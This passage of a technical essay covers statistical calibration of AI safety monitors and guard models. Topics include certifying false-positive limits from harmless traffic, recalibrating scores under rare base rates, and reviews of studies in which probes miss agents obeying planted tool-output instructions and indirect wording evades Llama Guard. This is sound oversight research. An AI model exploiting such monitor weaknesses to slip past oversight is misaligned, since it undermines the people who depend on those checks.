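Some published tests use much smaller samples than these. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) set thresholds for target rates of 1% and 5% using only 51 safe transcripts. The observed false-positive rate could only be 0%, 2.0%, 3.9% and so on, and the strictest limit that can be certified with 51 transcripts is 5.7%. The study therefore reports recall alongside the false-positive rate observed in the test.

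The minimum sample produces a stricter threshold than the company needs, because the true rate averages only a third of the limit. A larger sample allows a lower threshold and so more recall. For a limit of 0.02%:

| Harmless tasks | Rank of the threshold | Average true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14,978 | 1 | 0.0067% |
| About 78,500 | 10 | 0.0127% |
| About 585,000 | 100 | 0.0171% |

A company that handles a million tasks a day could collect the largest of these samples in one day. Spreading the sample over several weeks would be better, because tasks from a single day may come from the same software release or a few very active customers, and dependent tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

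Other bounds need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound that adds a margin of $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the target rate. At 95% confidence, shrinking that margin to 0.02% takes about 46 million harmless tasks. The margin is the same size across the range of scores, whereas the Beta distribution becomes much narrower near the top.

### Ties at the threshold

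Tied scores can only make the true false-positive rate lower than the Beta distribution implies, provided the monitor flags only scores above the threshold. The limit still holds, but recall can fall to zero. The monitor in the earlier example gives its top score of 95 to 0.2% of harmless tasks and to 60 of the day's 100 dangerous ones. In a sample of 78,500 harmless tasks, about 157 score 95, so the threshold, which is the tenth-highest score, is also 95. No task scores above 95, so the monitor never raises an alert. Flagging scores equal to the threshold would give a false-positive rate of 0.2%, ten times the limit.

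*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) mentions adding a little random noise to break ties. This brings the false-positive rate back near the target, but picking randomly among the tied tasks would still catch only a few of the 60 dangerous ones.

### Dangerous tasks hidden in the sample

A company rarely knows that its calibration tasks are all harmless. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 unlabelled tasks contains about three dangerous ones. A good monitor gives them some of the highest scores in the sample, which pushes the threshold up.

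The loss of recall can be severe, even for a monitor that ranks every dangerous task above every harmless one. If the sample contains three dangerous tasks and the threshold is set at the highest score, a new dangerous task triggers an alert only if it scores above all three. The chance of that is one in four, so the monitor's recall would be 25%.

Dangerous tasks hidden in the calibration data don't usually push the false-positive rate above its limit. Bashari and colleagues prove that these tasks make the threshold stricter than intended, as long as they tend to score higher than harmless cases. In their tests on six image datasets, 3% of the calibration cases were of the kind the detector was meant to find. With a target of 1%, the actual false-positive rate was 0.5%. Removing all the hidden cases would have raised the share detected by 55%.

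Deleting the most suspicious cases without checking them also removes harmless ones. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 3% of scores, the false-positive rate rose to 2.7%. When they labelled only the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed the real positives, the false-positive rate was 1.0% and detection rose by 52%, almost the full gain. Labelling 50 cases at random was useless, because a clean sample of 50 is too small for a 1% limit.

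At very low rates, labelling takes even less work, because reviewers can read the sample from the highest score down and stop once they have found $r$ harmless tasks. The score of the last one is the threshold, and no label further down could change it. For a threshold at rank 1 in a sample of 30,000, reviewers would expect to read at most about four tasks. The 0.01% limit requires 29,956 harmless tasks, so the sample could contain up to 44 dangerous ones without invalidating the result.

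The few labels have to be correct. If a reviewer marks a harmless task as dangerous, the threshold drops and the false-positive rate rises, just as they do when someone deletes the top scores without reviewing them. These labels are also the ones people are most likely to dispute, because borderline tasks collect at the top of the ranking. With so few labels, having a second reviewer check them adds little work.

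### What harmless cases leave unknown

At the same threshold, a monitor's recall can differ greatly between two sets of dangerous requests, and this difference can't be measured from harmless traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne then tested the monitors on 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness with the same intent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the most indirect ones.

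The indirect versions were also the most dangerous. Gemma-4-31B, the model the monitors were protecting, answered 340 of them at least once in eight tries, compared with 12 of the blunt requests. Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of those 340, and the best of the four text-reading monitors caught 55%. Users' wording could therefore change recall drastically even if the calibration data stayed the same.

### Limits on the average, and on misses

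Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare two kinds of guarantee for a monitor that reads an LLM's output as it appears. They count one false alarm per safe sequence, however many of its steps cross the threshold. Their first method, conformal risk control, limits the false-positive rate on average. With $n$ safe sequences, of which a share $\hat{R}$ would trigger an alarm, the operator chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

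$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

The extra term counts the next safe sequence as a false alarm. This method needs $1/\alpha - 1$ sequences, which is 4,999 for a limit of 0.02%. The rank method needs three times as many at 95% confidence.

The average is taken over many possible calibration sets, but a company has only one. With 4,999 tasks, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and the true rate has about a 37% chance of being above 0.02% and about a 14% chance of being above 0.04%. An average guarantee is reasonable for a company that recalibrates often, since high and low rates balance out. A company that will keep one threshold for months needs the second kind of guarantee, which, like the rank method's, holds for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

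Both methods kept false alarms within their limits in tests on mathematical solutions and harmful text. The average version caught more unsafe sequences, as expected from its lower threshold. But the limits in these tests included 5% and 10%, hundreds of times looser than 0.02%. Recall depended far more on the score than on the calibration method. With a limit near 30%, scores from a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while scores based on the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions caught about half.

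Schirmer and colleagues also reverse the method to limit missed detections. They calibrate on unsafe sequences and choose the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within a set limit. Under the sample-size formula, at least 29 dangerous cases are needed to guarantee at least 90% recall with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 290,000 tasks would contain that many, and someone would have to find them without relying on the monitor. Simulated attacks are easier to get, but the guarantee then covers only dangerous cases that resemble the simulations.

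A single threshold can't meet strict limits on both misses and false positives unless the monitor separates dangerous cases from benign ones well enough. In the mathematics tests, a low limit on misses led to a high false-positive rate.

Tong and colleagues use Neyman-Pearson classification, in which the goal is to find the classifier with the highest recall among those that meet the limit on false positives. The rank method enforces the limit for any scoring method, but choosing between scoring methods still requires dangerous cases. Tong and colleagues therefore plot a range for the share of dangerous cases missed at each limit, which shows when there are too few data to tell two methods apart.

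Their framework can limit the error rate on either class. In one example, they predicted state-led mass killings and limited the rate of missed killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before a killing began. They used half of those 60 to train the score, which left 30 for setting the threshold, just above the 29 needed for a 10% limit at 95% confidence. For the best classifier, they suggested a 20% limit on misses at 90% confidence, if forecasters could accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other cases.

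### Extending the tail with a fitted curve

A company with only 2,000 harmless tasks cannot certify a limit of 0.02% by rank. It could instead fit a curve to its highest scores and extend the curve beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, provides the curve. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. With $p_u$ for the share of harmless scores above $u$,

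$$P(S > t) \approx p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the tail and $\xi$ its shape. A positive $\xi$ means a long tail, and a negative one means the scores have a maximum. Setting the right-hand side to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives the threshold:

$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses this formula to forecast floods, where regulators may demand more confidence than the flood records can support. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 scores in that group. It describes its target rate as "not a guaranteed false-positive rate".

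A small example shows why. The top 2% of 2,000 tasks is 40 scores. Suppose the scores are logarithms of odds, with $u=3$ and $\sigma=1$. Reaching 0.02% means extending the curve to a rate 100 times lower than the 2% above $u$, and the result depends heavily on $\xi$:

| Fitted shape $\xi$ | Threshold for 0.02% |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.0 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 |

With 40 scores, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.16, so we can barely distinguish neighbouring rows. If the fitted value is −0.2 but the true value is 0, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 6.0 is about 0.10%, five times the limit. If the true value is 0.2, the rate is about 0.19%.

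Pasche and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees the right false-alarm rate only as the sample size approaches infinity, and that a finite sample can give a threshold that is too low. They propose using the upper end of a confidence interval as a safer threshold. To keep false alarms to 0.02% of harmless tasks, an operator could estimate the score that only 0.01% of them exceed and take the top of its 99.99% confidence interval. This guarantees an average rate at or below 0.02% if the interval is correct, but the interval depends on the fitted curve. Intervals from bootstrapping, which refits the curve to resampled data, are sometimes not conservative enough.

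Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, list further sources of error for monitors of physical systems, including the choice of $u$, dependence between cases and changes after calibration. They recommend testing the threshold once on data that has not been used before. But for a false-alert rate of 0.02%, that test needs about 15,000 harmless cases even if none triggers an alert. With that many cases, the company could have certified a threshold by rank without fitting the curve.

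The method may work particularly badly for LLM monitors. Authorised security testing might make up 0.1% of a company's traffic and receive the highest scores of any harmless work. A sample of 2,000 tasks would contain about two such cases, so the other 38 scores in the tail would mostly determine the curve. Published tests at the relevant rates are also hard to find. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), on monitoring data streams, notes that the curve can in principle extend to rates too low for the sample to measure directly, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%. A fitted threshold is best treated as provisional until the company has collected enough harmless tasks to measure one directly.

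### Gao's audit of four monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) applied the rank method to activation probes in four settings. The probes predicted whether a user's message was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. Gao compared each probe with a monitor that had only the visible information, and with a combination of the two. Before calculating the test results, Gao set each threshold to keep the false-positive rate within a limit of 5% or 10%, with 95% confidence. No setting reached the target of 80% recall at both limits.

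| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Calibration units without the event | False positives and recall, 5% limit | False positives and recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, combined | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instructions, last-token probe | 0.803 | 100 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Planted instructions, averaging probe | 0.922 | 100 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
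| Browser tasks, last-token probe | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

The probes did help in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, the combined monitor caught 64% of high-stakes messages, and the text-only monitor caught 38%. For refusals, the figures were 72% and 61%. Some of the refusal requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, the combined monitor still caught more, 71% against 62%.

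The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Gao ran an agent ten times on each case and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, since each safe attempt is another chance for a false alarm. A case counted as detected if at least one unsafe attempt scored above the threshold. The probe that averaged the model's internal activity over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit.

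Part of the contrast arises because that AUROC ranks single attempts, while the recall is for groups of ten. The choice of unit mattered for other monitors too. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt on each case, the monitor without a probe caught 5 of 14 dangerous cases at the 5% limit, instead of 2 of 38. The 38 dangerous cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. With 38 cases, an observed recall of zero is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%, which would still be very poor.

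A second probe read only the model's internal activity at the last token of the request. Its threshold for the 10% limit should have kept the false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 new benign cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result at least that bad would have been about 0.2%.

For the browser agent, Gao had 23 independent calibration units. The 10% limit requires 29 and the 5% limit requires 59, so the rule set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success. The strictest limit Gao could have certified with 23 units is 12.2%.

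### Too little data, poor separation or changed traffic

These results look the same in a summary that reports only a missed recall target, but they need different remedies. The browser monitor needed more harmless units, which a company can usually collect from its own traffic. Until the company has them, nobody can tell whether the monitor performs well at this limit.

More harmless units would not have brought the refusal monitor up to its recall target at the 5% limit. One way to check is to drop the safety margin and see how much recall rises. When Gao did this with the refusal probe, recall rose only from 72% to 75%, because most of the missed refusals scored no higher than many requests that the model answered. At the 10% limit, dropping the margin raised recall from 78% to 81%, just over the target, but the false-positive rate reached 11.4%. A larger calibration set might have been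 enough to meet the target at that limit.

A monitor that separates cases poorly needs a better score. Gao retrained the refusal probe to optimize its ranking only at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false positives. A similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, so the improvement at 10% needs to be confirmed on new data.

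The probe with 18.7% false positives had enough calibration units to certify a threshold, but its new cases differed from the calibration cases. The Beta bound holds only if both come from the same distribution. A larger sample of the old traffic would only have given a more precise estimate of the false positive rate on that traffic.

The resulting error can be large. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies in calibration later flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's. The requests and the format of the source documents had both changed, so either could be responsible. The threshold also caught only 1 of the first model's 19 real failures, while a looser one had caught 11.

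Before relying on a threshold, a company can test whether traffic has changed by running the monitor on tasks from after the calibration period. With false alerts limited to 0.02% of harmless tasks, a million new tasks should produce at most about 200 false alerts, and at most 100 real ones if the base rate is still 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 alerts arrive, either harmless traffic has changed or dangerous tasks have become much more common, and reading a few dozen alerts should show which.

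The overall false-positive rate can also hide a higher rate in one part of the traffic. In Gao's test with planted instructions, the monitor without a probe raised two false alarms at the 5% limit, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. A company that wants the limit to hold for each kind of work has to calibrate each kind separately. To be 95% confident that ten kinds all meet a limit of 0.02%, it can require 99.5% confidence for each one, which takes about 26,500 harmless tasks of each kind.

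## Turning scores into probabilities when positives are scarce

A threshold set from harmless traffic limits false alerts, but it doesn't give the probability that a flagged task is dangerous. A company needs that probability to apply the cost rule, which in the $50,000 example justifies a review when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. It also needs probabilities to report how much risk remains and to merge alerts from several monitors into one queue, because a score of 0.8 from one monitor may indicate much less danger than 0.8 from another.

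A company with one monitor and a fixed number of reviewers doesn't need probabilities. If it reviews the 200 highest-scoring tasks a day, transforming the scores with a function $g$ that always increases doesn't change which tasks those are, because a score $s$ is above a threshold $t$ exactly when $g(s)$ is above $g(t)$. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses this fact to prove that such recalibration can't change recall, the false-positive rate or the likelihood ratio. The paper concerns tools that predict violent re-arrest before trial, where base rates are 2% to 5%. With a likelihood ratio of 3 and a base rate of 5%, only 14% of a tool's "high-risk" flags are right, whatever probabilities the tool attaches to them.

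The ranking can change if the company fits a separate function for each kind of traffic, because a coding task and a chat with the same raw score may then get different probabilities. The ranking can also lose detail if the function has flat stretches, where different raw scores get the same probability.

### Four recalibration methods

Recalibration uses held-out labelled cases to fit a function from raw scores to probabilities. Three common methods work with log odds. For a raw score $s$ between 0 and 1, let $z = \ln(s/(1-s))$ be the log odds and $p$ the recalibrated probability.

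Temperature scaling divides the log odds by one number, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{z}{T}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 50%. Temperature scaling never moves a score of exactly 50%, so it can't correct a monitor that overestimates danger everywhere.

Platt scaling is logistic regression with the score as its only input. It fits a slope and a shift:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = az + b$$

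Beta calibration allows different slopes at the two ends of the scale:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\ln s - b\ln(1-s) + c$$

When $s$ is close to 1, $\ln s$ is almost zero, so $b$ controls the highest scores and $a$ the lowest. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the result is Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of danger never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and fits the step function closest to the outcomes under that constraint. Wherever a group of cases has a higher share of dangerous ones than the next higher-scoring group, the method merges the two and uses their combined share as the probability for both.

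The number of dangerous cases limits the precision of all four methods. If $k$ dangerous cases fall in some range of scores and harmless cases are plentiful, the 95% margin of error on the odds in that range is roughly a factor of $e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}}$ either way. That is a factor of 1.9 for ten cases, 1.4 for 30 and 1.2 for 100. The three curves pool all the dangerous cases to fit a few numbers, whereas isotonic regression has to estimate each step from the cases on it. The numbers of cases below are rough guides based on this formula:

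| Method | Numbers to fit | Dangerous cases needed | Above the highest-scoring dangerous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | A few dozen | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Platt scaling | 2 | A few dozen | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Beta calibration | 3 | A few dozen, including some at the top | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Isotonic regression | One for each step | About ten for each step | Stays at the last step |

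The last step of the staircase is often too high. Its value is the largest share of dangerous cases among the top $k$ scores, taken over all values of $k$. If the highest-scoring case is dangerous, the share at $k = 1$ is 100%, so every future case with a higher score gets a probability of 100%.

Isotonic regression can work well when predictions cover the whole range of probabilities, not just a thin tail. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) makes predictions across that range, estimating the chance that three systems steered by camera images will stay safe. Isotonic regression gave the best calibration for one of them, a racing car, and a closely related method did so for the other two.

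### Correcting for the base rate

Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression give probabilities whose average matches the base rate of the cases used to fit them. Temperature scaling may not match even that rate, because it fits only a slope. A company that wants enough dangerous cases will use an enriched set, perhaps half dangerous, and the resulting probabilities will be far too high for real traffic. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. The odds for a given score are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of that score, in the enriched set as well as in real traffic. If the likelihood ratio is the same in both, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

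$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

If a monitor is calibrated on a set in which half the examples are dangerous, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that an example is dangerous. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior odds drop from 1 to $1/9{,}999$, so the odds for that example drop from 19 to $19/9{,}999$, a probability of 0.19%. For a score of 99.9%, the odds drop from 999 to $999/9{,}999$, a probability of about 9%.

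| Calibrated probability in a half-dangerous set | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% | 0.19% | 0.019% |
| 99% | 9.0% | 0.98% | 0.099% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 99.99% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

A company that knows its base rate only to within a factor of ten can estimate these small probabilities no more precisely. It can still make some decisions. For example, with a review threshold of 0.1%, a task at 99.9% is worth reviewing in all three columns.

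The correction requires a probability calibrated at a known base rate. A raw token probability doesn't correspond to any base rate, so the company has to recalibrate it on the enriched set before correcting it.

The correction also magnifies errors at the top of the scale. Suppose the highest-scoring dangerous case in a half-dangerous set has log odds of 6, and a new task arrives with log odds of 9. Platt scaling has to extend its line to reach that task. With no shift, three plausible slopes give these results:

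| Fitted slope | Probability in the enriched set | Probability at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 99.99% | 45% |

The middle column would score equally well on any calibration metric. Isotonic regression can do worse because it can assign a task a probability of 100%, which has infinite odds. Multiplying infinite odds by $1/9{,}999$ leaves them infinite, so the task would stay at 100% however rare the event.

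It helps for the calibration set to contain far more harmless cases than dangerous ones. If a monitor scores 60% of dangerous tasks and 0.006% of harmless ones above some threshold, a score above it has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. When about one task in 10,000 is dangerous, a task flagged at that threshold has about an even chance of being dangerous. A few dozen dangerous cases are enough to estimate the 60% roughly, and a few hundred thousand tasks from ordinary traffic are enough to estimate the 0.006%, but 100 harmless cases are too few to measure a rate that low.

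### Logistic regression with rare events

Political scientists faced the same problem when predicting wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They show that researchers can keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, saving up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, as long as they correct the result.

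One option is to fit the regression on the enriched set and then subtract a constant from its intercept. With $\bar{y}$ for the share of events in the sample and $\pi$ for the true base rate, the constant is

$$\ln\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}}\right]$$

If half the cases in the fitting set are dangerous and the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, the base-rate correction in log odds is $\ln 9{,}999$, or 9.2. The other option is to weight the cases during fitting, so that each harmless case counts 9,999 times as much as each dangerous one. Weighting works better if the true relationship isn't a logistic curve, but the usual formula for its standard errors is badly wrong, so King and Zeng recommend a robust version.

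They advise collecting roughly two to five times as many non-events as events when non-events cost money to collect, and as many as possible when they are free. Harmless tasks cost a monitor's operator almost nothing, and calibrating the top of the score range requires them.

Even with the right base rate, ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. In a simple case where only the intercept is unknown, King and Zeng approximate its bias as

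$$\frac{\bar{\pi}-0.5}{n\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average probability and $n$ the number of cases. For rare events this is close to $-1/(2k)$, with $k$ the number of events. Ten events give a bias of −0.05, which makes small probabilities about 5% too low, so that 0.20% becomes 0.19%. The margin of error with ten events is a factor of 1.9, so in this case noise is a much bigger problem than bias.

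The bias can be larger for cases with extreme values. King and Zeng simulated datasets of 20,000 cases with an event rate of 0.15%, or about 30 events. Correcting the coefficients and averaging over the remaining uncertainty changed the estimated probability by up to 1.8 percentage points. The largest change must be among the cases with the highest estimated probabilities, which are also the cases that trigger a monitor's alerts, because probabilities elsewhere in these simulations are well below 1%.

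With very few dangerous cases, the regression may have no solution. If a calibration set contains only five, a good monitor could easily rank them all above every harmless case. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and every probability becomes 0% or 100%. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, a reply to King and Zeng, favours penalised likelihood, which discourages extreme coefficients and gives an answer even when this happens. King and Zeng tested a version of it and found that its estimates almost always differed from those of their own method by less than half a percent. Penalised likelihood is therefore the safer default for Platt scaling on a handful of dangerous cases.

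### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

The correction needs the base rate of real traffic, which a company usually doesn't know. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from the scores of unlabelled cases. Their method starts with the base rate of the enriched set, $\pi_0$, and repeats two steps. It corrects each calibrated probability $p_i$ for the current estimate $\pi_t$:

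$$p_i^{(t)} = \frac{\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\,p_i}{\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_0}\,p_i + \frac{1-\pi_t}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-p_i)}$$

It then averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, $\pi_{t+1}$, and repeats the process until the estimate settles. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, used here to search for the base rate that makes the new scores most likely.

Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. EM estimated a true share of 20% as 21.4% and a true share of 10% as 14.7%. Solving for the base rate from the share of flagged cases was less accurate, giving 24.2% and 18.1%. Both methods' estimates were too high, shifted towards the 50% share in the training set.

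An error of 4.7 percentage points matters little when the true share is 10%, but it is 470 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Both methods have to attribute high scores either to dangerous cases or to harmless ones that look suspicious. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* shows that false positives dominate the flagged share when events are rare. A small error in estimating how many harmless cases score high can therefore exceed the total number of dangerous ones.

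Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and the company measures the false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless tasks. The standard error of that measurement is about 0.03 percentage points, or 320 false alerts per million tasks. In a day with a million tasks, the monitor flags about 90 dangerous tasks and 1,000 harmless ones. If the company measured the false-positive rate as 0.07%, it would expect only 700 false alerts, attribute the other 390 alerts to dangerous tasks, and estimate a base rate of 0.043%, more than four times the true rate. If it measured 0.13%, it would expect 1,300 false alerts, which is more than the total number of alerts, so its best estimate of the base rate would be zero, and correcting the scores with that estimate would turn them all into 0%.

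Reducing the standard error to 20 tasks in a million would take about 2.5 million harmless tasks, and even a slight change in harmless traffic would still make the estimate inaccurate. EM is more efficient than counting flags because it uses the whole range of scores, but it depends on the same comparison. When dangerous events are this rare, a company has to estimate the base rate by having people audit real traffic.

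### When the dangerous cases are synthetic

The base-rate correction assumes that dangerous cases in the enriched set have the same distribution of scores as real ones. Saerens and colleagues list this among their basic assumptions, and Abbasi and colleagues rely on it when they recalculate precision for rare attacks. The assumption is hard to satisfy when real incidents are so scarce that a company writes its own examples or has a language model write them.

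King and Zeng warn against drawing positives and negatives from different populations. In their medical example, a researcher compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. Besides having cancer, the patients have sought medical care and found the right specialist. A regression will treat those other differences as signs of cancer.

Invented numbers show the effect on a monitor. Suppose synthetic attacks are more blatant than real ones, and the base rate is 1 in 10,000:

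| | Synthetic dangerous | Real dangerous | Harmless | Calculated probability of danger | True probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 90% | 30% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Below the threshold | 10% | 70% | 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.007% |

The calculation overstates the probability that a flagged task is dangerous by a factor of nearly three, and understates the probability for unflagged tasks by a factor of seven. The company expects to miss ten of every 100 dangerous tasks but misses 70.

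In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of bluntly worded requests and 15% of indirect ones at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. At a base rate of 1 dangerous prompt in 10,000, a company that calibrated on the blunt requests would estimate that a flagged prompt had a 0.93% chance of being dangerous. If real attackers used the indirect wording, the actual chance would be 0.15%.

Synthetic cases can also differ from real ones in style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared German texts by people with AI-written counterparts and found that even classifiers based on short word sequences could tell them apart well. If all the dangerous cases in a training set are AI-written and the harmless ones come from real users, a probe may learn to detect AI writing instead of danger. Its calibration would look excellent on that set, because every AI-written case there is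 dangerous.

Laubrock also found that adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its judgments of who had written newspaper and textbook material, but inverted its ranking of chat messages. Recalibrating with an increasing function can't fix this, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

One remedy is to generate harmless tasks in the same way as the dangerous ones, so that style no longer separates the two. King and Zeng suggest a similar comparison in medicine, between patients and people who took the same liver test and turned out to be healthy. They add that the conclusions apply only to people who would take the test. Similarly, a monitor calibrated on matched synthetic tasks gives good probabilities for synthetic tasks, but not necessarily for real ones.

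A few real incidents can at least test the assumption that real attacks score like synthetic ones. If 90% of synthetic attacks score above a threshold and real incidents follow the same distribution, the chance that five or fewer of ten real incidents score above it is about 0.2%. The test is valid only for incidents found without the monitor's help, since those it flagged have high scores by definition.

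### The guard-model study

The most detailed evidence on recalibrating language-model monitors comes from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. The researchers tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Guard models are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers used the token probabilities of the two verdicts to measure each model's confidence, then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of that confidence.

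None of the models was well calibrated. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% on one set of prompts to 68.1% on another. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The three Llama Guard models that Liu and colleagues examined further mostly erred by calling unsafe texts safe. Instruction tuning may partly explain the poor calibration, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it tends to worsen the calibration of language models even as accuracy improves.

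A model could classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Calibration also varied with which model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, although these figures come from only 69 and 45 responses.

Liu and colleagues then tried three ways of recalibrating without labelled data from each test set. They fitted a temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it everywhere. Contextual calibration gives the model a blank input and divides each later probability by the one for the blank. Batch calibration divides by the average probability over a batch of unlabelled cases. These are the average ECEs for some of the models:

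| Guard model and task | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |

Contextual calibration helped most models on prompts, and temperature scaling helped most of them on responses, but the gains were usually small. Labelled cases from the dataset under test helped more. Fitting the temperature on 100 cases from WildGuardMix cut Llama Guard's error on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 19.9%, while a temperature fitted on XSTest cut it to 26.0%.

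Contextual and batch calibration would make probability estimates for rare events worse. WildGuard gives a blank input a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of danger by 199, whereas correcting from a balanced set to a base rate of 1 in 10,000 requires dividing them by 9,999. Batch calibration in effect treats the average case as equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If a monitor's average score on ordinary traffic is 2%, a task that scores 2% comes out at 50%. Liu and colleagues suspect that unbalanced labels explain batch calibration's poor results. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is unsafe, it raised Llama Guard 3's error from 7.6% to 24.9%.

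Among the study's datasets that included safe cases, the lowest share of unsafe cases was about 13%, so the study can't show how well any method calibrates rare events. It does show that a recalibration fitted on one source of text often fails on another, which is a problem at any base rate.

### Later tests

Newer guard models are better calibrated on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text by how well it fits each of the two classes. The paper also reports the share of all cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence, which is closer to what matters for a monitor. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, did considerably worse than LLaDA-Guard on both measures.

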